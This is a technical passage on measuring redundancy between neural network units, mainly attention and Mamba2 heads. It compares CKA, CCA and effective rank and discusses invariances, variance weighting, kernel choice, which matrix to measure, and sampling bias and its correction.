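CKA does not change when a unit's outputs are rotated, reflected, multiplied by one constant or shifted by a constant vector, or when their columns are reordered. Rotation, reflection and reordering preserve the inner products between outputs because each multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, and XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of CKA equally, and centring removes the shift.

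CKA does change under other invertible linear maps, such as stretching one column. Suppose one unit writes two uncorrelated patterns at equal strength, and a second unit writes the same patterns but with the first pattern at ten times the strength. Either unit's output can be computed exactly from the other's, yet their CKA is (100 + 1)/(√2 × √10,001), or about 0.71.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should behave this way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, summarises the two sides. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo the map without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues gave three reasons against this.

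Their theorem applies to representations with at least as many columns as inputs. Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices with p ≥ n, and each has linearly independent rows. We can add rows to each to get square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, so XA = Y. Any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third matrix. For example, suppose one unit gives two tokens the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives them (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Such a measure gives both units the same score, even though the first separates the tokens clearly and the second hardly separates them at all.

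The other two reasons concern how much a layer's outputs vary along different directions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so a linear map that changes the amount of variation also changes what the next layer learns. The amount of variation is also not arbitrary. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same image network from two random starts, the largest principal components of a middle layer looked alike in both.

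Kornblith and colleagues point out that no measure can be invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual columns without being invariant to every invertible linear map. This is because every such map is a rotation followed by a rescaling of each column and another rotation.

The theorem matters less for attention heads than for whole layers, because a head with 64 outputs runs into the problem only with about 64 tokens or fewer, and researchers normally use thousands. The argument from training applies to heads too, but it concerns how a network learns, while redundancy usually concerns a trained network. In a trained network, Raghu's point is strong, since the output projection can undo any invertible map applied to a head's outputs. A high CKA is therefore evidence that two heads overlap, but heads with a moderate CKA may still carry exactly the same information.

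### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the main measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. In the example of units A and B, the first correlation is 1 and the second is 0, so the average is 0.5.

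Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on whether the correlations are squared before averaging.

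CKA's advantage did not carry over to transformers. In the same test on ten translation models, each with 12 sublayers, the results depended on where in the sublayer the researchers recorded the outputs. Directly after the attention or feed-forward step, CCA with squared correlations found the right sublayer 95.3% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. After the step that adds the result back to the token's vector, the figures were 95.2% and 73.6%. CKA did better at only one of the four recording points. The transformer results are more relevant to attention heads, but they also concern matching layers between networks rather than finding duplicates within a layer.

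CKA has also pointed to real redundancy between layers. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's outputs confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

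### Large directions dominate

The difference between CKA and CCA is easiest to see in terms of principal directions. Each principal direction of a unit has a pattern across the tokens, which records how far each token lies along it. Write uᵢ for the patterns of the first unit, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ for their squared singular values, which are proportional to the variances. Write vⱼ and μⱼ for those of the second. Then

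CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that CKA compares every pattern of one unit with every pattern of the other and weights each squared cosine by the variance along both directions. Squared CCA sums the same squared cosines without weights and divides by the number of directions. Unit A has squared singular values of 16 and 4, and unit B has 4 and 4. One of B's patterns has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each of A's patterns, and the other has a squared cosine of 0 with both. The numerator of CKA is 16 × 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 4 × 0.5, which is again 40.

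If two units share a direction, centred kernel alignment multiplies the direction's variance in one unit by its variance in the other. A direction with ten times the variance of another in both units therefore has a hundred times the weight.

Suppose two heads have 64 outputs each and share one direction, which has a variance of 10. The other 63 directions in each head have a variance of 1, differ between the heads and are uncorrelated. The numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100, and each head's squared variances add up to 100 + 63 = 163, so CKA is 100/163, or 0.61. But the shared direction holds only 10/73 of each head's variance, or 14%. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the shared direction.

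| Variance of the shared direction | CKA | Share of variance in common | Squared CCA | Effective rank of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 14% | 0.02 | 62.6 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 24% | 0.02 | 61.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 61% | 0.02 | 53.3 |

CKA exceeds 0.5 when the shared direction has only about eight times the variance of the others. The effective rank barely changes over the same range, so a layer can have a high mean off-diagonal CKA while each of its heads uses nearly all its directions. Anyone who read the CKA of 0.86 as "86% redundant" and deleted one of these heads would permanently lose 76% of that head's variance.

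The same weighting can also hide overlap. If the heads instead share the 63 small directions and each has one large direction of its own, CKA is 63/163, or 0.39, although the heads have 63 of 64 directions and 86% of their variance in common. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the more general result that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of outputs can push their CKA close to zero if there are many more samples than dimensions.

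Repeating a pattern inside a unit has the same effect as increasing its size. A head that writes one pattern into four columns gives it four times the variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this reweighting for features in general. If one unit writes two uncorrelated patterns of equal variance once each, and another writes the first pattern four times and the second once, their CKA is 5/(√2 × √17), or 0.86, even though they contain the same two patterns. Low dimensionality within one head can therefore change its measured overlap with another.

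*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tested how much this matters in practice by gradually adjusting random noise to raise its similarity to recordings of brain activity. When the researchers maximised CKA, the noise came to match the largest principal component early and the smaller ones only at scores close to 1. On one of five sets of recordings, the adjusted noise still encoded the task information less well than the real recordings as CKA approached 1. The researchers also replaced single components of the recordings with noise and found that CKA fell with the square of the lost component's variance, as the formula predicts.

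Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness when they tested CKA on a language model. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, until each measure showed a bigger change than it shows between two BERTs trained from different random starts. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the remaining components had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A weighted form of CCA reached its threshold at about 55% of the components, when accuracy was still 75%.

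That sensitivity is also a drawback, because the weighted CCA responds strongly to ordinary variation between training runs. In the same study, it rated layer 7 of one BERT as less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own network, so this variation outweighed the differences between layers. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of outputs to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, fell between the other two measures in sensitivity, needing the loss of about 85% of the components to detect a change.

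There is a case for giving large directions more weight. Kornblith and colleagues found that two separately trained image networks shared mostly their largest directions. In the second-to-last layer they shared about ten, which was the number of classes in the task. Small directions may be little more than noise, yet CCA gives them the same weight as large ones. But CKA's weighting, by the product of the variances, follows from the choice of a cosine between Gram matrices, and Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether another weighting would be better. For a pair of heads, the squared cosines and variances behind the score are more informative than the score itself, because they show whether a CKA of 0.6 comes from one dominant direction or from many.

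### Other kernels

Linear CKA uses the inner product as its measure of similarity between tokens. Other kernels can take its place in both Gram matrices, and as Klabunde and colleagues note, this choice determines which transformations leave the score unchanged. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Researchers normally choose σ as a multiple of the median distance between outputs, so that rescaling all the outputs still leaves the score unchanged. With a small bandwidth, only close neighbours count as similar, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the resulting score as a measure of local, nonlinear structure.

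A Gaussian kernel can detect relationships that a linear one cannot. Suppose that one unit outputs −1, 0 and 1 on three tokens and another outputs the squares, 1, 0 and 1. Their correlation and linear CKA are both zero, although the second output is a function of the first. The median distance between outputs is 1 for both units. Gaussian CKA is 0.63 when the kernel's bandwidth is half the median distance, 0.26 when it equals the median distance and 0.01 when it is five times the median distance.

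The score returns towards the linear value because, when σ is large, exp(−u) is almost 1 − u, so the kernel is approximately a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centring removes the constant, and centred squared distances are equivalent to centred inner products. Alvarez shows that the gap between Gaussian and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², so doubling a large bandwidth divides the gap by four. The gap also depends on the ratio of the largest distance between outputs to the median distance, so data with a few very distant tokens need a larger bandwidth before the two scores agree.

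Kornblith and colleagues reported similar results from both kernels in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. In the image networks, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance matched the linear kernel's accuracy of 99.3%, while a bandwidth of 0.2 lowered it to 80.6%. The transformers were an exception, because at one of the places compared, linear CKA found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.4 found it 98.1% of the time.

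For redundancy among heads, however, the linear kernel is easier to interpret. The output projection is a linear map, so it can use a linear relationship between two heads' outputs but cannot square a pattern. A reader could take a Gaussian CKA of 0.63 between the two small units to mean that one could replace the other, but no change to the output projection would make that possible.

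## Which matrix to measure

Effective rank and CKA each take a matrix, and a trained network contains many to choose from. A researcher can measure a head's weights, its outputs before or after the output projection, or the memory that a state-space head carries along the sequence. Each can be measured one unit at a time or across the whole layer. This choice can determine whether the same layer looks almost fully redundant or hardly redundant.

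### Inside one unit or across all of them

The effective rank of a unit's output matrix describes only that unit. To estimate the number of distinct units, we need a matrix with one row per unit. Each row can hold a unit's centred Gram matrix, flattened into a vector and scaled to length 1. The inner product of two rows is then the CKA of the two units, so the matrix of pairwise CKA scores is the Gram matrix of these rows. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to the number of units, and its effective rank is an effective number of units.

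The table below gives effective ranks for three layers, each with four heads of two columns. All patterns have equal size and are uncorrelated.

| Layer | Each head's outputs | All outputs side by side | Table of CKA scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different heads, each writing one pattern into both columns | 1 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Two pairs of identical heads, two patterns per pair | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
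| Four identical heads with two patterns | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

The heads in the first layer have low-dimensional outputs but don't duplicate each other, while the second layer's only redundancy is duplicate heads. Concatenating the head outputs gives an effective rank of 4 out of 8 for both layers, so that figure alone isn't enough to decide whether to make the heads smaller or delete half of them.

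The effective rank of a similarity table is also called the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023 as a measure of diversity. *VendiRL* (2025), a paper on training agents to learn varied skills, quotes their description of it as "the effective number of dissimilar elements in a sample". The score depends heavily on the similarity measure used. For the ring of four filters with neighbouring correlations of 0.5, the correlation matrix has an effective rank of 3.08, while the CKA table, which contains the squares of those correlations, has an effective rank of 3.76. For units with a single output, the CKA table's effective rank is never lower than the correlation matrix's, because squaring brings weak correlations closer to zero.

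In *Meta Expert*, Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a redundancy score from such a table for mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. They run every expert on the same tokens, tabulate the pairwise similarities and take the Gini coefficient of the table's eigenvalues, which measures how unequal they are. The coefficient is the average absolute difference between two eigenvalues, divided by twice the mean eigenvalue. If E experts are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the coefficient is 0. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − k/E, so Hua and colleagues interpret it as the fraction of expert directions that have collapsed into redundant ones.

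That interpretation is exact only for such all-or-nothing spectra. If 16 units all have a CKA of 0.5 with one another, the table has one eigenvalue of 8.5 and fifteen of 0.5. Its Gini coefficient is 0.47, which, read this way, would mean that 7.5 of the 16 directions had collapsed, although no eigenvalue is zero. The effective rank of the same table is 7.1 and its participation ratio is 3.4. Whenever all pairs of E units have the same CKA m, the Gini coefficient equals m(E − 1)/E, so with many units it is close to the mean off-diagonal CKA.

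Hua and colleagues call their similarity linear CKA, but their printed formula takes the cosine between two experts' covariance matrices, which have one row per output dimension. Linear CKA uses Gram matrices, which have one row per token. Two experts that write the same pattern into different output dimensions therefore score 1 under linear CKA but 0 under the printed formula, while two that write unrelated patterns into the same dimension score 0 under linear CKA but 1 under the printed formula. This may be only a slip in notation, since the accompanying text lists the invariances of linear CKA. But anyone who implements the printed formula will measure which dimensions the experts use rather than whether they respond alike to the same tokens.

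In Hua and colleagues' experiments, redundancy and prediction error both fell as more of the experts became available to every layer. But when the model used more layer-specific experts for each token, redundancy fell and the error rose. Splitting the shared experts into two pools added some redundancy but slightly reduced the error.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) applies similar summaries to tables of CKA between whole layers. The effective rank, the participation ratio and a score based on the table's average entry ranked thirteen language models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.98. The choice of summary may matter little for ranking similar models, but it greatly affects the count itself, as the gap between 7.1 and 3.4 shows.

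### Stretching a head without changing the network

An attention head's outputs are weighted averages of its values. Multiplying every value vector by a matrix S therefore multiplies every output by S as well. If S is invertible, the head's block of the output projection, W, can undo the change:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) (VS)(S⁻¹W) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) VW

A network's weights can change while it still computes exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention layer's behaviour determines only the product of the value matrix and the output projection, not either matrix alone.

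CKA and effective rank do depend on S when a researcher computes them from the head's own outputs. Take two heads with two outputs each, one carrying a pattern that both heads share and the other a pattern unique to that head. The three patterns are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The numerator of CKA is 1 × 1 and each head's squared variances add up to 2, so CKA is 1/2. Let S multiply the shared pattern by 10 in both heads, and let the output projection divide it by 10. The shared variance becomes 100, and CKA becomes 100²/(100² + 1). If S multiplies the two unshared patterns by 10 instead, CKA becomes 1/(100² + 1).

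| Change inside both heads | CKA | Effective rank of each head | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | Unchanged |
| Shared pattern × 10 | 0.9999 | 1.36 | Unchanged |
| Unshared patterns × 10 | 0.0001 | 1.36 | Unchanged |

Even if nobody stretches a trained network in this way, the task alone does not fix the scale the network settles on. That scale may still mean something, which is part of Kornblith and colleagues' case against ignoring all linear maps. However, without biases or weight decay, gradient descent in very small steps keeps W_VᵀW_V − WWᵀ at its starting value, where W_V is the head's value matrix. Zhao and colleagues discuss how symmetries produce conserved quantities like this one. The initial weights, the optimiser and any weight decay therefore help determine how a head divides its scaling between the two matrices. Heads within one network share these conditions,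 so comparisons between them should be less affected than comparisons between differently trained networks or different architectures.

Engineers already use the freedom to change S. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations of the values that make a language model easier to store at low precision. Rotations don't affect CKA or effective rank, but the same algebra also permits stretches, which do. In many recent models, several heads share one set of values to save memory, and *GaugeQuant* notes that all heads in such a group must then use the same rotation. This leaves fewer independent choices, but stretching the shared values would still alter every head in the group.

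Measuring after the output projection removes the problem, because each head's contribution to the layer is its output multiplied by its block, and S cancels in that product. If both blocks in the example originally send the head's two patterns in perpendicular directions at equal strength, the contributions have a CKA of 0.5 and an effective rank of 2 in all three rows of the table. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) recommends working with the product of the value and output matrices for the same reason. The contribution is also what the rest of the network receives.

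CKA between contributions still does not depend on where in the shared vector each head writes. Two heads that write the same pattern in perpendicular directions have a CKA of 1, even though a later layer can read the two copies separately. This score is usually right for measuring redundancy, because the second copy adds no information about the tokens.

### Why filters and Mamba2 heads allow less stretching

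Most convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function to each filter's output before the next layer uses it. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rotating the outputs of two filters before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can give a different result from applying ReLU alone. For example, ReLU turns the outputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

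*Contravariance Theory* proves more generally that if two networks match up to linear maps and shifts at two successive layers, the individual ReLU units that the task uses must also match one to one, up to scaling. This is because each ReLU bends the function where its input crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can remove the bend. A filter whose input never crosses zero on the data has no such bend.

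The only remaining arbitrary choice for a ReLU filter is a positive scale factor, which the next layer can undo. Changing this factor does not affect pairwise CKA between filters, which is a squared correlation, but it does affect the effective rank of the whole layer. Four uncorrelated filters of equal size have an effective rank of 4, and multiplying one of them by 10 lowers it to 2.21. Scaling every filter's output to unit variance before computing the effective rank removes this dependence. Batch normalisation, a common step that standardises each filter's output over a batch of images, makes the scale of the preceding weights irrelevant, so outputs recorded before it have an arbitrary scale.

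Mamba2 allows even fewer such transformations. *GHOST* (2026), a paper on shrinking Mamba2 models, describes the order of operations. The head's input passes through a short convolution and a smooth nonlinear function before it enters the recurrence. The layer then multiplies each number in the output by its own gate, normalises the result and applies the output projection. The gates differ between output dimensions and change at every token, so a matrix that mixes dimensions cannot pass through them unchanged. Scaling a single dimension would pass through its gate, but the normalisation then divides a whole group of numbers by their root mean square. The scaling changes that divisor by a different factor at each token, so a fixed output projection cannot correct for it.

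The normalisation creates a different difficulty. When a normalisation group spans several heads, a head's contribution after the projection depends on its neighbours. Dao and Gu added the normalisation after the gate because larger models had tended to become unstable. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) points out that shrinking a signal before the normalisation need not leave it smaller afterwards. Suppose a group contains one number from each of two heads, 3 and 4. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the first head's 3 becomes 0.85. If the second head's number falls to 0, the root mean square drops to 2.12 and the same 3 becomes 1.41. Outputs recorded straight after the recurrence do not have this problem, but they leave out the gate and the projection.

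### Heads that only a group can replace

Pairwise scores can all be close to 0 even when every head is predictable from the rest. Suppose 16 heads write uncorrelated patterns of equal size, and a 17th writes their sum divided by 4, so it has the same variance as the others. Its correlation with each of the 16 is 1/4, so its CKA with each is 1/16, or 0.06. The other 120 pairs have a CKA of 0. The mean off-diagonal CKA is 16 × (1/16) / 136, or 0.007.

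A linear prediction from the 16 heads reproduces the 17th exactly. Because the 16 are uncorrelated, the share of variance they explain together is the sum of their squared correlations with the 17th, and 16 × 1/16 is 1. Each head explains only 1/16 of the variance, so comparing heads in pairs does not show that the dependence is complete. Each of the 17 heads is also fully predictable from the other 16. The first head's output, for example, is four times the 17th's minus the outputs of the other fifteen. However, only one head can be removed as redundant, because the 16 that remain are linearly independent whichever one is removed.

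The spectrum of the CKA table does not help much. Its eigenvalues are 1.25, 0.75 and fifteen 1s, which give an effective rank of 16.94 out of 17. The eigenvalues of the ordinary correlation matrix are 2, 0 and fifteen 1s. The zero shows that one output is an exact linear combination of the others, so the ordinary rank is 16. Squaring the correlations to obtain CKA removed this zero. Even the effective rank of the correlation matrix, 15.67, would not identify the problem by itself, because a single pair of identical heads among 17 gives the same eigenvalues.

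Detecting this kind of redundancy requires analysing several heads at once. One option is to predict each head's output from all the others and record the share of variance explained, which can be high in trained language models. Another is to put all the outputs side by side in one matrix and compute its ordinary rank, as in Casper and colleagues' count of non-redundant units. However, real outputs are noisy, which makes a regression more informative than an exact rank.

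The rank of the layer's summed output also depends on all heads jointly. It is at most the dimension of the space that the heads' output directions span together, although *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) states that the two are equal. If two heads write the same pattern in perpendicular directions, those directions span a plane, but the sum is one pattern along one diagonal and has a rank of 1. The rank therefore falls below the limit when two heads duplicate each other. When the output projection is square and invertible, the summed output has the same rank as the heads' outputs placed side by side, because multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank.

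### Heads that write almost nothing

Because both measures ignore overall scale, a nearly silent head has the same weight in a layer average as a loud one.

Suppose a layer has eight heads. Two strong heads write the same pattern, and the other six write unrelated patterns at a hundredth of the amplitude. One of the 28 pairs has a CKA of 1 and the rest have 0, so the mean off-diagonal CKA is 0.04, and the effective rank of the CKA matrix is 6.7 out of 8. By either measure, the layer has little redundancy. But the two strong heads account for 99.97% of the total variance, so almost all of the layer's output is one pattern written twice. If instead the six weak heads shared one pattern and the two strong heads wrote unrelated ones, the mean off-diagonal CKA would be 0.54, and the layer would look redundant because of heads that hardly affect its output.

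A measure that keeps the heads' sizes gives a different answer. In the first example, if the contributions are placed side by side without rescaling, the effective rank computed from the squared singular values is 1.00. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that a constant factor can move between an attention head's values and its output weights without changing its contribution, so a head's size must be measured after the output projection.

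A head with a small output can still be important, because a later layer can amplify it. Measuring size after centring can also mislead. A head that adds the same large vector to every token has no variance and would count as silent, but removing it could change every later layer. A sensible report gives each head's average contribution and variance alongside its similarity scores. Sun and colleagues similarly combined rank with size to choose which heads to prune, though they measured the heads' memory states rather than their outputs.

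### Weights, outputs and memory

Comparing heads by their weights requires no sample inputs, but the choice of weights matters. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, point out that rotating a head's queries and keys together changes both matrices without changing its attention. They therefore multiply each head's query matrix by the transpose of its key matrix, because such rotations don't change the product. Each head's product becomes one row of a matrix, and they measure head diversity by the effective rank of the table of inner products between rows, as a percentage of the number of heads.

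*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses a version of linear CKA that treats a head's internal dimensions as the samples, so it pairs the first dimension of one head with the first dimension of the other, and so on. This pairing is arbitrary, because rotating the internal dimensions of only one head, and compensating in that head's other weights, changes the score without changing what the head computes.

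O'Neill and colleagues report their measure both with and without centring, which here means subtracting the average product of all the heads. In a model of 2.5 billion parameters with 18 heads per layer, the two versions give:

| Design | Uncentred | Centred | Centred, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| One set of keys and values for all heads | 86.2% | 91.0% | 96.4% |

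O'Neill and colleagues interpret the rise in the second row as compensation, in which heads that must share keys make their queries more different. The uncentred and centred columns are not directly comparable, because subtracting the average from 18 rows leaves at most 17 independent directions, so the centred score cannot exceed 17/18, or 94.4%. The last column divides the centred score by that limit. With this correction, centring accounts for almost all of the apparent fall in the first row, and the recovery in the second row is larger than it appears in the published percentages.

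Heads with diverse weights can still produce similar outputs. The query-key product leaves out the values, which all heads share in the second design. Weights also describe how a head would respond to inputs that never occur. Suppose two heads attend to the same tokens and treat one input direction identically, at strength 1. Each also responds at strength 10 to a further direction of its own, but no real token has a component along either of these further directions. The cosine between the heads' value-output products is 1/101, or about 0.01, although their contributions are identical on all real data.

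Outputs avoid this problem because they reflect only the inputs in the sample. For the same reason, the result holds only for that sample, and heads whose outputs match on encyclopaedia articles may differ on computer code. In Mamba2, heads with the same internal quantities can still have unrelated outputs. Heads in the same group share B and C, the vectors that govern writing to and reading from the memory. If two such heads also have equal step sizes and equal decay, they combine past tokens with exactly the same weights, but each head applies those weights to its own inputs.

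A third option is the memory state of a recurrent head, whose rank measures how much the head is storing at one moment. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari, 2026) analyses how keys and values shape this rank in linear attention, a family of designs that compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size matrix. The states of trained models often have low rank. Nazari could frequently halve their size while predicting text only modestly worse, which suggests that a low rank can indicate unused memory.

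However, a head with a low-rank state can still produce varied outputs. If a head clears its state at each step and stores only the current token, it adds one key-value product to an empty matrix, so the state always has a rank of 1. Each output is a multiple of the current value vector, and over thousands of tokens these outputs can span all 64 dimensions. Conversely, a head with a full-rank state produces outputs along a single direction if the state stays constant and every query points the same way. The rank of a state also depends on when the researcher records it, because a state that starts empty has a rank of at most five after five tokens.

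In a basic state-space model, multiplying the state by an invertible matrix and adjusting A, B and C to match also leaves the outputs unchanged. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026), a study of how training noise spreads, proves this for linear recurrences in general. The state's effective rank can therefore change while the model computes the same thing. Mamba2 passes B and C through a nonlinear function, so its weights cannot produce every such change.

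A similar choice arises when the units are whole layers. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running vector, so one can compare either the updates or the running totals. Gahtan and colleagues show that the totals are highly similar by construction. If all updates have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with one another, the totals after layers 16 and 32 have a CKA of 16/32, or 0.5, because the second total contains the first. In a model with L layers, the average entry of the CKA table is (L + 1)/2L. The effective depth, which is one divided by that average, therefore stays below 2 however many layers the model has.

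The 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B has an effective depth of about 1.3 when measured on its running totals, below the value of 1.97 for uncorrelated updates. Measuring the updates themselves removes the similarity built into running totals but raises the figure only to about 2.1, so the updates are also similar across this model's layers. A low score does not mean that the model would work with only one or two layers, so Gahtan and colleagues warn against using the score to decide which layers to prune.

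## Errors from sample size, outliers and noise

Unlike the exactly uncorrelated patterns in the examples so far, patterns from unrelated real heads show chance correlations in any finite sample of tokens. CKA squares these correlations, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and unrelated heads score above zero. Too few tokens also make each head look lower-dimensional than it is. Both errors exaggerate redundancy. Noise, however, usually makes heads look less redundant by lowering CKA and raising effective rank.

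### Why unrelated heads score above zero

Suppose that two unrelated heads have d outputs each, all random and independent with mean zero and variance 1, on n tokens. In the column form of CKA, the numerator adds up d² squared inner products, one for each pair of columns. The inner product of two unrelated columns is zero on average, but its square is n on average, so the numerator is about d²n. The denominator contains the same sum for each head with itself. The d inner products of a column with itself have squares of about n² + 2n, and the d(d − 1) inner products between different columns have squares of about n. Together these make dn(n + d + 1), and dividing gives

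CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

Without a bias correction, the centred kernel alignment measured between unrelated heads on a finite sample is above zero. For heads with 64 outputs, this floor is 0.39 on 100 tokens, 0.06 on 1,000 and 0.006 on 10,000. Keeping it below 0.01 takes about 100 independent tokens per output dimension. A single filter has only one output dimension, so its floor is about 0.001 on 1,000 image positions.

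*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula for matrices of different widths, taken from a 2008 paper by Smilde and colleagues. If a head's outputs are correlated or differ in variance, the participation ratio of their covariance matrix replaces d. This can distort comparisons between models, because the model whose heads use more directions would appear to have more overlap. On 1,000 tokens, unrelated heads have a floor of 0.06 if their participation ratio is 64, but 0.01 if it is 10.

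Murphy and colleagues tested the effect by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns. By Smilde's approximation, it should rise from 0.07 at 10 columns to 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. For random matrices, CKA can approach 1 only if both have far more columns than rows.

They then compared two image networks with recordings of people's brains. One set came from scans of three people looking at 720 images, with about 1,000 measurement points in the primary visual cortex. Shuffling the rows of the brain data paired each network output with the response to a different image, which should have removed any real similarity. Yet ordinary CKA was only slightly lower than with the correct pairing. Shuffling made no difference for a second kind of recording, magnetoencephalography.

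Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain data, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. The formula above offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling a matrix's rows doesn't change its participation ratio, so the floor stays the same. Independent random columns have a higher participation ratio, which raises the floor.

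### Debiased CKA

In the token form of CKA, the floor comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, where each token's squared length is positive whether or not the heads are related. The remedy is to leave out the diagonal and adjust the centring to match. With the diagonal set to zero, let rᵢ be the sum of row i and t the sum of the whole table. Each off-diagonal entry kᵢⱼ becomes

kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

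and the diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two adjusted tables.

For the small units A and B, whose ordinary CKA was 0.43, debiased CKA is −0.5. True CKA is never negative, so the negative estimate must be due to sampling error, which is large here because there are only four tokens. Keeping negative values when averaging over many pairs of heads avoids the upward bias that replacing them with zero would bring back.

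In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, debiased CKA was close to zero for random and shuffled data and small but positive for correctly paired brain scans. Ordinary CKA had obscured the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble the early layers of image networks and later areas resemble later layers, but debiased CKA reproduced it.

Debiasing also makes it possible to process a large sample in batches. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version of CKA that averages the terms of the numerator and denominator over batches, then divides. Averaging the ordinary CKA scores of separate batches would not remove the bias. With 64 outputs per head and 256 tokens per batch, the floor for unrelated heads stays at 0.20 however many batches are averaged.

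"Debiased" estimators of CKA are still biased. *Centered Kernel Distance*, from November 2026, reports that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The numerator and each part of the denominator have unbiased estimators, but the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. For example, if a denominator is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2 and the reciprocal of that average is 0.5, but the average of 1/1 and 1/3 is 0.67. A different formula cannot remove the bias, because for a finite set of possible inputs the average of any estimator is a polynomial in the inputs' probabilities, and no polynomial can reproduce the division and square root in CKA.

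The paper instead studies a squared distance between Gram matrices, which needs no division and has an unbiased estimator. But this distance depends on the overall scale of the outputs, so two copies of a head that differ only in output scale would count as different.

The remaining bias in debiased CKA is usually small if the researcher records every output of each head. Recording only some of them causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that if two populations of neurons have participation ratio γ and a researcher records Q neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q) times its true value. With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40. The formula assumes very large populations, so it does not apply exactly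 to a head with 64 outputs, but recording a random subset of columns to save memory should still cause this kind of error.

### Neighbouring tokens

All these formulas assume that the rows are independent samples, but tokens from the same text are not independent. Outputs at neighbouring tokens depend on nearly the same earlier tokens, and the memory of a state-space head changes slowly if its decay is slow. A head's outputs therefore often change gradually along the text.

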